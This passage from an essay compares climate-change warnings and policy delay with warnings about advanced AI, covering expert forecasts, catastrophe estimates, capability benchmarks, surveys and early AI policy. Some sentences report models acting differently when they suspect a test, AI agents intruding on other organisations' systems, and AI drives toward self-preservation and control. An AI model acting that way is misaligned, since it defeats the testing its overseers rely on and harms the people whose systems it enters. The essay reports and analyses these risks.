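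Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The infinite loss disappears if probability falls fast enough as outcomes become more extreme, or if the welfare anyone can lose is limited. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* adds that, for Nordhaus, the right amount to spend also depends on how well society can apply new knowledge. If people can notice trouble and change course, they can avoid some of the worst outcomes. Weitzman had considered this and answered that the climate responds to CO2 over centuries, which leaves less room for correction.

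Nordhaus is right that the infinite result cannot be used to set a budget. Taken literally, it would justify unlimited spending on several dangers at once, and Weitzman noted that remedies such as nuclear power have fat tails of their own. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The basic idea is that the importance of extreme outcomes depends on how quickly their probability falls as the damage rises. They deserve the most weight when the damage has no obvious limit, experience cannot rule out the worst, and there would be no time to correct a mistake.

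### Who gains and who pays

The calculations so far add up everyone's gains and losses, but in practice different people gain and lose. The American economist Mancur Olson explained the consequences in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A self-interested person will work for a shared benefit only if

own share of the benefit × total benefit > own cost.

Suppose a regulation would save ten million people $100 each and cost ten companies $10 million each. The benefit is $1 billion and the cost is $100 million, so the regulation is worth having. But each company has reason to spend millions opposing it. Each citizen would gain only $100 and could hardly change the outcome alone, so most do nothing and the companies may win.

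Olson argued that large groups overcome this problem mainly by forcing members to contribute or by offering benefits only members get. He underestimated how many people would join campaigns out of conviction. Concentrated interests can also support prevention, as DuPont did once it expected to sell replacements for CFCs. But delay is more likely when a few organised groups would pay for prevention and have no replacement product to sell.

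Rival states face a similar problem. Suppose a state gives up 3 by holding back, and its restraint brings both it and its rival a benefit of 2. If both hold back, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one does, it loses 1 and its rival gains 2. Each state is better off refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and gain nothing. If holding back also lets the rival take the lead, a state gives up even more. An agreement can work if each state can check what the other is doing and penalise cheating. If a state's own restraint brought it a benefit of 4 instead of 2, it would hold back without any agreement.

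The benefits of research are also diffuse. Schelling's example is the worldwide search for places to store captured CO2 underground, which no private company could do profitably. The knowledge that would justify waiting may therefore never arrive unless governments fund the research. Diffuse benefits explain why people delay even when delay is collectively a bad choice, so they don't show that delay is wise.

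### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British inquiry into the motor car, which concluded that dust from unsurfaced roads was the most serious problem.

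In the numerical example, this dependence makes late prevention more expensive. If its cost rises from 2 to C, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (C + 20q). If none of the harm becomes unavoidable (q = 0), waiting is cheaper than acting now until C reaches 10, because the government has only a one in five chance of having to pay C. If 30% of the harm becomes unavoidable (q = 0.3), waiting is cheaper only until C reaches 4.

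The dilemma does not show that governments should always act early. An early rule for cars would probably have dealt with dust and missed the exhaust fumes. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose faults people can find quickly and correct cheaply, and keeping alternatives available. This is more urgent when people come to depend on a technology faster than they learn about it. Spray-can makers could still give up CFCs easily after years of using them. Ha-Duong and colleagues report that, without special policies, new energy sources have taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to half of their potential. That leaves decades for learning, but replacing an established source can take just as long.

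## Experiments on how people judge distant and uncertain harm

Whether it makes sense to delay action depends largely on how much harm becomes unavoidable in the meantime. Experiments suggest that even well-educated people underestimate this harm from CO2 emissions. Psychologists have also tested whether people discount harm because it is far off or because they do not know that experts agree about it.

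### Confusing emissions with concentration

In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) tested graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a task that Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018) describe in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*. Participants read that emissions add CO2 to the air, that oceans and plants remove it, and that emissions are about double the removals. They then see a graph in which the CO2 in the air rises gradually and levels off by 2100, and sketch the emissions and removals that would produce it. According to Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, 84% of the 212 students gave physically impossible answers. A typical wrong answer shows emissions rising and levelling off, just as the CO2 does.

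The students had confused a flow (emissions per year) with a stock (the amount in the air). The stock changes according to

CO2 next year = CO2 this year + emissions − removals.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney compare the mistake to believing that a bathtub filled faster than it drains will never overflow. In the figures Sterner and colleagues gave their participants, people emit about 36 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, and forests and oceans remove about 18 billion. The remaining 18 billion tonnes raise the concentration by about 2.3 parts per million a year. Even if neither flow changed for 30 years, the concentration would rise by about 69 parts per million. If governments then steadily halved emissions over another 30 years, with removals still at 18 billion tonnes, it would rise by a further 35 parts per million before levelling off. To keep it level, emissions would have to continue falling,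 because forests and oceans take up less when people emit less.

Someone who thinks the concentration rises and falls with emissions would expect no rise in the first 30 years and a fall in the next 30. "Wait and see" looks nearly harmless to that person, since a later cut would quickly undo the damage. They are in effect setting q, the share of harm that becomes unavoidable, close to zero in the earlier calculation of when waiting is worthwhile.

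Other researchers have repeated the result many times. Xie and colleagues report that in earlier studies only 6–44% of participants answered correctly. In their own experiment, 141 students and staff at an Australian university chose between four graphs, and 44% chose the right one. Sterner and colleagues gave a similar task to 214 people taking a free online course on sustainability, and 21% got it right.

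But the mistake may not reflect a deep misunderstanding. Sterner and colleagues also asked some participants directly how emissions and removals must compare for the CO2 to stop rising. When asked this way, 54% answered correctly, and 70% did so when the question was about water in a bathtub. Most people knew the principle but did not see that it applied to the graph. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* likewise attributes the mistake to how researchers present the problem. However, when participants went back to the original task after answering the easier question, only 28% got it right, which was not a reliable improvement.

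It is also unclear whether the mistake makes people want to wait. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggested that it might explain weak support for climate policy better than impatience or uncertainty does. But 93% of the online learners who gave an opinion on policy wanted strong action immediately, even though most had failed the task. In the Australian experiment, nobody chose "wait and see" even before starting, and people who answered correctly were not reliably more likely to prefer acting now over going slowly. Neither group included enough people who wanted to wait, so the idea remains largely untested.

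The scientists in the history of CO2 did not make this mistake. Even Arrhenius and Plass, who wrongly assumed that emissions would stay constant, expected the gas to keep accumulating. Schlesinger may have missed this, but he gave a different reason for waiting.

### Harm that is decades away

Many campaigners assume that people neglect climate change because it seems remote. The assumption draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, happen to strangers, or are unlikely. According to the theory, people would picture a drought next summer in concrete terms, such as empty reservoirs, but would have only a vague idea of a drought in 2085.

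The theory has done badly in recent tests. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, ran four experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. One of them, with 2,941 participants, repeated a 1998 study of distance in time. Psychologists measure such effects by d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The original study found a d of 0.92, which would put the average person in one group above about 82% of the other group. The new one found a d of 0.08, which lowers that figure to about 53%, close to the 50% expected if there were no effect. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 randomly chosen studies failed to replicate when repeated with larger samples.

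People might still care less about distant harm for some other reason. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019), in *Climate Change From a Distance*, tested this on 319 students in Perth, Western Australia. Most of them watched a map of the region dry out over 70 years. The researchers varied the dates so that severe drought arrived in 2014, 2050 or 2085. Each student then received $10 and could donate any amount of it to a real conservation charity. The students gave about $6 on average, and the date made no reliable difference. If anything, those who saw the drought arrive in 2014 gave less.

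This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the dates also did not change how distant climate change felt to the students. Students shown the date 2014 may have thought the drought was normal, since they were already living through it. Earlier experiments had given mixed results. In one that Wang and colleagues describe, American conservatives supported climate policy most when they read that major effects would reach New York in 2066, the latest date tested.

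van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that distance is a major barrier to action. Opinion polls show that most people already think climate change is happening now and close to home. That is a good reason not to build a campaign on making it feel nearer, but it also limits what the experiments can show about the past. An official in 1977 was reading about effects that would become evident after 2000. Nobody can put a modern participant back in that position.

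The students in Perth all saw a definite date, so comparing early dates with late ones also does not show how people respond when nobody can give them a date. A harm that everyone expects in 2085 is distant, but its timing is not uncertain, and officials can plan for it as they do when they build a dam to last a century.

The largest test of messages about climate change compared eleven short exercises. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the exercises or to a control group that read a passage of literature. They measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, willingness to share information online, and effort. To measure effort, they let participants search up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations, and paid for a real tree for each page completed.

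| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making it seem closer | 2.3 points higher |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | Writing to someone in a future generation | 2.6 points higher |
| Willingness to share information | Reading material that aroused negative emotions | 12.1% higher |
| Pages completed for trees (0–8) | None | No increase |

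Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. Making climate change seem closer still raised belief, even among people who doubted it. But that exercise reduced the number of trees, as did writing the letter. Both exercises took longer than most, so participants may have run out of patience. By contrast, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reports that making climate change seem closer increased people's willingness to exert effort.

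Frightening material made people much more willing to share information, but it reduced support for climate policies among those who doubted climate change or were unsure of it. A campaigner who judged the message by how widely it spread would miss this drop in support.

The letter is relevant to diffuse benefits because writing it involves picturing someone who would gain from prevention. It worked on both believers and doubters. However, the gain was small, at 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the letter writers did not have to pay a carbon tax afterwards.

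### Telling people that experts agree

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested two messages on 10,527 people. The standard message said that climate scientists agree human-caused climate change is real, and the other added that they also agree it is a crisis. The standard message substantially corrected people's ideas about what scientists think (d = 0.47), but it only slightly increased their own belief in climate change.

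Neither message directly increased support for public action. The 27-country test also found no direct increase, although earlier American studies had found one. Adding the word "crisis" had no further effect. The messages worked best on people who had not heard them before or who had been most mistaken about scientists' views, including people on the political right and those with less trust in climate scientists. Telling people that scientists agree therefore does not seem to harden opposition, as some critics had feared it would.

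Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what experts think is easier than changing their minds about policy. The Academy's 1983 committee already knew what scientists thought, and it still advised against restricting fuel.

### Stated uncertainty and false alarms

Whoever wrote Exxon's 1988 memo evidently expected talk of uncertainty to weaken the warning. Calderon and colleagues tested a related idea, that unlikely events seem more abstract than likely ones, on 2,936 people and found practically no difference (d = 0.03). This does not show that the memo's writer was wrong, because the study measured how people thought about events, and a person can picture an unlikely flood vividly and still decide not to buy insurance.

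People can reasonably spend less to prevent a less likely harm, but it would be a mistake to treat an uncertain harm as though its probability were zero. An experiment could detect this mistake by giving everyone the same probability and telling only some of them how unsure the experts are. If those told about the uncertainty spent much less on prevention, disclosing it would have weakened the warning more than it should.

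False alarms raise a similar problem. Suppose half of all warners are careful and right half the time, and half are careless and right one time in ten. A listener who cannot tell them apart should give a first warning a 30% chance of being right. If it proves false, the warner is more likely to be careless, so the listener should trust that person's next warning slightly less, giving it about a 24% chance. But if the harm would cost ten times as much as the precaution, the precaution is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, so ignoring the second warning would be a mistake.

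The climate experiments described here could not show whether people overreact in this way, because their participants did not live through a failed warning. With slow harm, it is hard to tell when a warning has failed. By December 1976 it was clear that the swine flu epidemic had not come, but a prediction of warming within a century can look like a false alarm for decades. People may also blame one group of scientists for another's mistake, as Lee Raymond encouraged them to do when he brought up the old predictions of an ice age.

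### Participants and officials

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or internet users who read or watched something short. Revelle, Charney and Schelling had months, full reports and colleagues to argue with. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, 75% of the groups of four chose the right graph after ten minutes of discussion in an online chatroom, while people who spent the ten minutes reflecting alone did no better than before. There were only 20 such groups, but discussion exposed bad arguments that individuals had left unchallenged. An expert panel should be less prone to simple errors of reasoning than the people in most of these studies.

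Expertise does not fully prevent mistakes on the graph task. Xie and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people involved in a project on climate impacts also did poorly on it. These stakeholders are the closest the research comes to officials, but they were not choosing between coal and imported oil during an energy crisis.

Experiments on the public are more useful for explaining the period after 1988, when voters had heard of global warming and companies were paying to influence them. Vlasceanu and colleagues cite research in which public support was the best predictor of whether a climate policy was adopted. In 1977 hardly any voters had a view on CO2, so their psychology can explain little of what Carter did about it.

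### Messages about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran an experiment to test some critics' claim that talk of human extinction from AI distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination by automated systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who encountered accounts of existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms.

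Even if individuals can worry about two things at once, legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so their attention can still shift from one problem to another. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whose work the same review discusses, argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented social and environmental harms less visible. An experiment on individual readers cannot settle whether they are right. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at the wider evidence and judged the distraction argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate problems had not fallen and had in some cases grown. But attention to both immediate and existential risks might have grown because AI was in the news, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide.

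The experiment removes one reason for AI risk advocates to keep quiet about extreme risks. It does not show that greater concern leads people to support any particular law, and the climate studies give reason to doubt that it would do so automatically. Advocates also can't simply copy the message that climate scientists agree people are warming the planet, because AI experts still disagree about whether AI systems could escape human control at all. An accurate message about AI would have to report that disagreement, and it might have quite a different effect.

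## Forecasts, surveys and measurements of advanced AI

Experts disagree about when very capable AI will exist, as well as whether anyone could control it. Two surveys from the first half of 2026 gave middle estimates of 2033 and 2050, and the typical expert in the later one gave a one in five chance that such systems won't exist this century. The spread comes partly from uncertainty about the technology and partly from who answered and how the organisers worded the question.

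### When experts expect human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had moved from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years closer in about a year, during which ChatGPT came out.

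The wording of the questions mattered even more. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the 50% date to 2116, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Respondents who named the year in which they thought the chance would reach 50% gave a result 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, implied 34 years. The shift since 2022 was still real, because even 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37.

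The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a newer source, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

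These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100. Allowing for it, the chance of AGI is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

People who work on AI safety expect it much sooner. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. Their median date was 2033, and their answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a much earlier survey, from 2012–13, in which experts gave an even chance that it would arrive by 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

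| Date of survey | Who answered | Even odds of human-level AI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI experts | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 2060 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | 2033 | 7 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 24 |

The definitions differ, so the rows do not form a single series. LEAP left out physical work, which should make its date earlier, but it also required a product on sale and the agreement of most of the panel, which should make it later. The safety leaders included physical jobs and still gave a much earlier date. Selection probably explains part of the gap because, as a reader of the survey commented, people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. *Artificial General Intelligence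 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a similar bias among AI researchers in general, who may be unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve.

A median date also doesn't show how unsure each person is. Another comment on the safety leaders' survey cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for a scenario of very fast progress called *AI 2027*. In January 2026 he gave a 10% chance that AI far beyond human ability would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. The timing is therefore uncertain for AI in the same sense as it was for CO2 in the 1970s, though much more of the probability falls within the next twenty years. Harm from AI could also come before human-level AI arrives, after it, or never.

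Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too low than too high. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, both superforecasters and subject experts underestimated progress, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. A quarter of them put the chance at 30% or less. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution by AI agents to one of these problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

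Forecasters have also expected progress too soon. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to do 18 specific tasks, and by 2023 researchers expected 15 of them later than they had before. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Half of those forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030. Their accuracy on the next year's test scores lends that longer forecast only a little weight, because progress could slow or the remaining tasks could be harder than the tests.

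### How likely they think a catastrophe is

Between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

Only 15% of the 18,459 researchers reached by email took part, according to AI Impacts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who fear an AI catastrophe. If others like him stayed away, the answers make the field look more worried than it is. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but worried people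 within each group may still have been more likely to answer. In the extreme case that no one who failed to respond shared the worry, the 38% would fall to about 6% of the researchers contacted.

In May and June 2026, LEAP's experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

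| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The safety leaders' median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of power by 2100. The two figures measure different things, because people could permanently lose power without a tenth of them dying. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

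No one can check these numbers against a record of past AI catastrophes, but they still help show where the disagreement matters. If the loss would be a tenth of humanity, even a 2% chance would justify many cheap precautions, so someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 25% should argue mainly about expensive ones.

LEAP's experts were much more confident that AI would cause some serious harm. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 it would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event. Some forecasters thought such an event would lead governments to impose protections before anything worse happened. It would then serve as a warning, as the ozone hole did, unless nobody could correct the first serious failure.

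Some published figures are wrongly described as probabilities. LEAP's first report presented 23% as the probability that experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the panellists had in fact predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" to describe 2030. A panellist could predict 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid". The organisers later corrected the text, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

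### Capability scores and Keeling's curve

Keeling's curve settled one argument about CO2 because it tracked the gas that causes warming. AI also has rising curves, and they are much steeper.

| Measure | Start | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems solved) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects done acceptably) | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |
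| METR time horizon (length of software task) | 1.5 hours, 20 April 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes, 8 May 2026 |

The FrontierMath scores come from the news site QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, which runs the test, revised it between the first and last scores, so the two are not strictly comparable. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic published the latest score when it released its model Claude Fable 5.2. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert, and reports the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

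METR's figure doubled in 18 days only because the organisation added one new model to its results, so the doubling is not a growth rate. But it shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and they expected eight hours by 2030. The new model had almost reached 3.4 hours before the survey closed on 11 May.

AI test scores have a maximum, so once models solve nearly every problem in a test, it can no longer measure their progress and someone has to write a harder test. The amount of CO2 in the air has no such ceiling, and instruments at Mauna Loa have measured that same quantity since 1958.

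All three AI measures track capability rather than danger. They are evidence for the first of Carlsmith's six premises, that people will be able to build the AI systems he describes at an affordable price. They are not evidence that those systems would seek power or that people would fail to stop them. Keeling's curve did not measure danger directly either, but climate sensitivity links the CO2 it recorded to warming. Nobody has an equivalent for AI, so nobody can calculate how much a ten-point gain on the Remote Labor Index changes the chance of losing control of AI.

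Safety tests are meant to measure the danger itself, but models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected this in 96% of cases. A closer equivalent of Keeling's curve would be the rate at which AI systems in ordinary use get around their operators' restrictions, measured the same way for many years.

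### Do AI researchers know the safety arguments?

Dismissing safety arguments without reading them would be disciplinary gatekeeping by the AI field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how well researchers know these arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, and 9% were safety researchers.

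"Instrumental convergence" is the technical name for the idea, which Carlsmith also uses, that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Yet 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some people evidently accept the idea without knowing the term.

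People who knew the terms were somewhat more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

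Field suggests that unfamiliarity may cause some of the scepticism. Scepticism could also lead to unfamiliarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The small group of safety researchers may account for much of the correlation, because they know the terms from their work and were far less inclined than the others to call the risks overstated. Most of them also came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

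Field's experiment tested more directly whether warnings change people's minds. Participants rated a set of statements, read one of four short texts, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Participants' views hardly changed, and the differences were too small to be reliable. A few minutes' reading might not be enough to change an expert's mind, but the result doesn't support the hope that hearing the argument would be enough to persuade sceptics.

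Beliefs about when AGI might arrive may matter more than vocabulary. In the same survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and this opinion was closely connected with their other beliefs about AI.

An older sign of gatekeeping came in 2009, when a panel of the main American AI association was sceptical of what it called "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". Since then the warning has gained prominent supporters inside the field, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won its highest award. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Callendar never had that much support from meteorologists.

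### How safety researchers treat their critics

Some safety researchers also discount critics for lacking the right expertise. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) classes some sceptics as "non-experts", such as psychologists and web developers, and others as "wrong experts", meaning AI researchers who do not specialise in safety. Together these labels rule out critics from other fields and most critics within AI, leaving mainly people who chose to work on the danger. Yampolskiy also defines denial of AI risk as doubt that contradicts the "scientific consensus", and takes that consensus from the safety community.

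*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) classifies doubts by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that the doubts are mistaken. In one of the objections it covers, the computer scientist Michael Littman compares designing safety mechanisms for AGI now to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Part of the reply is that safety researchers have already published a great deal. This shows that the work is possible, but not that it will be useful for machines that do not exist yet. A better part of the reply is that AI systems are already in use, so some of the technology already exists.

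Both papers set out dozens of objections and try to answer them, and Yampolskiy calls the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings". He also lists insults aimed at safety researchers, including "alchemists" and "fearmongers". Because the two papers share an author, they cannot show how the whole field behaves.

People inside the community made a related complaint about the safety leaders' survey. One commenter thought the people invited to the meeting represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Others said that campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people who study present-day harms were underrepresented or unlikely to attend. The organiser conceded that the meeting selected for concern about existential risk, but denied that its reading list had strongly influenced the answers. Readers who take "AI safety leaders" to mean everyone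 who studies the dangers of AI will misjudge how much agreement there is.

### Opinions on the pace of AI

Tech Brew (2025) describes a 2025 survey in which 51% of AI researchers thought their field's work would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The questions differ, so the two results do not prove that researchers have changed their minds.

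Most Americans also want AI development to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 and found that 55% to 77% thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending partly on the wording. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

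Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in each. In one of them, a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be concerned, so this does not mean that 73% expect a disaster.

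The public expects less from AI than experts do, both good and bad. Public respondents to LEAP gave a 35% chance that an AI event would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. They expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2037, seven years later than the experts did. But only 42% of them thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

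Events in the preceding months may have influenced the autumn polls. Hendrix notes that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems, and that industry leaders had called for a slower pace. Voters in 1977 had not seen CO2 cause any comparable events.

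## What has been done with warnings about advanced AI

Warnings about advanced AI began decades before anybody could build it, and for most of that time they included no requests to governments. Since 2023 they have come with specific requests, often from the companies that make the systems. Governments have responded with research institutes, summits, voluntary agreements and some laws on testing and disclosure, but no major AI power has limited how capable a system may become.

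### From Wiener to Bostrom

In 1960 Wiener published one of the earliest warnings, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, in the journal Science. He argued that a machine might act too fast for people to intervene, so they had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. Four months later Science printed a reply by Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts. Samuel argued that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out what its instructions imply. But Wiener's argument did not depend on machines having a will, because a machine that follows badly chosen instructions exactly can still do harm.

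Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that could design better machines than people can, and so leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it would probably exist before 2000. He also believed that human survival depended on building it soon, so a reader who agreed with him had no reason to slow down.

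The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Elon Musk recommended the book and gave $10 million for research on AI safety, and thousands of people signed an open letter in 2015 calling for such research. Many specialists thought the concern premature. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of the main American AI association, and 92.5% of the 80 who replied thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. The question was about timing, so the result does not show that they thought superintelligence would be safe. Partly in response to the warning, Musk and Sam Altman had meanwhile helped to found OpenAI, a new company that hoped to build advanced AI safely.

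### The 2023 letters

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though he added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a rival AI company, xAI, that summer.

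The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton and Bengio all signed it. The statement named no measures, which probably made signing easier for company leaders who had no intention of pausing.

Governments reacted within months. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release. In October President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain set up an institute to test advanced models, and the United States soon did the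 same. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

President Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. By then, an AI bill in Canada had also failed. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass casualties. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries out the law to affect AI policy across the United States and abroad.

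### How much evidence should come before rules

When Newsom vetoed the first bill, he said AI rules must be "based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. They were worried about making rules too early, which is one side of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe.

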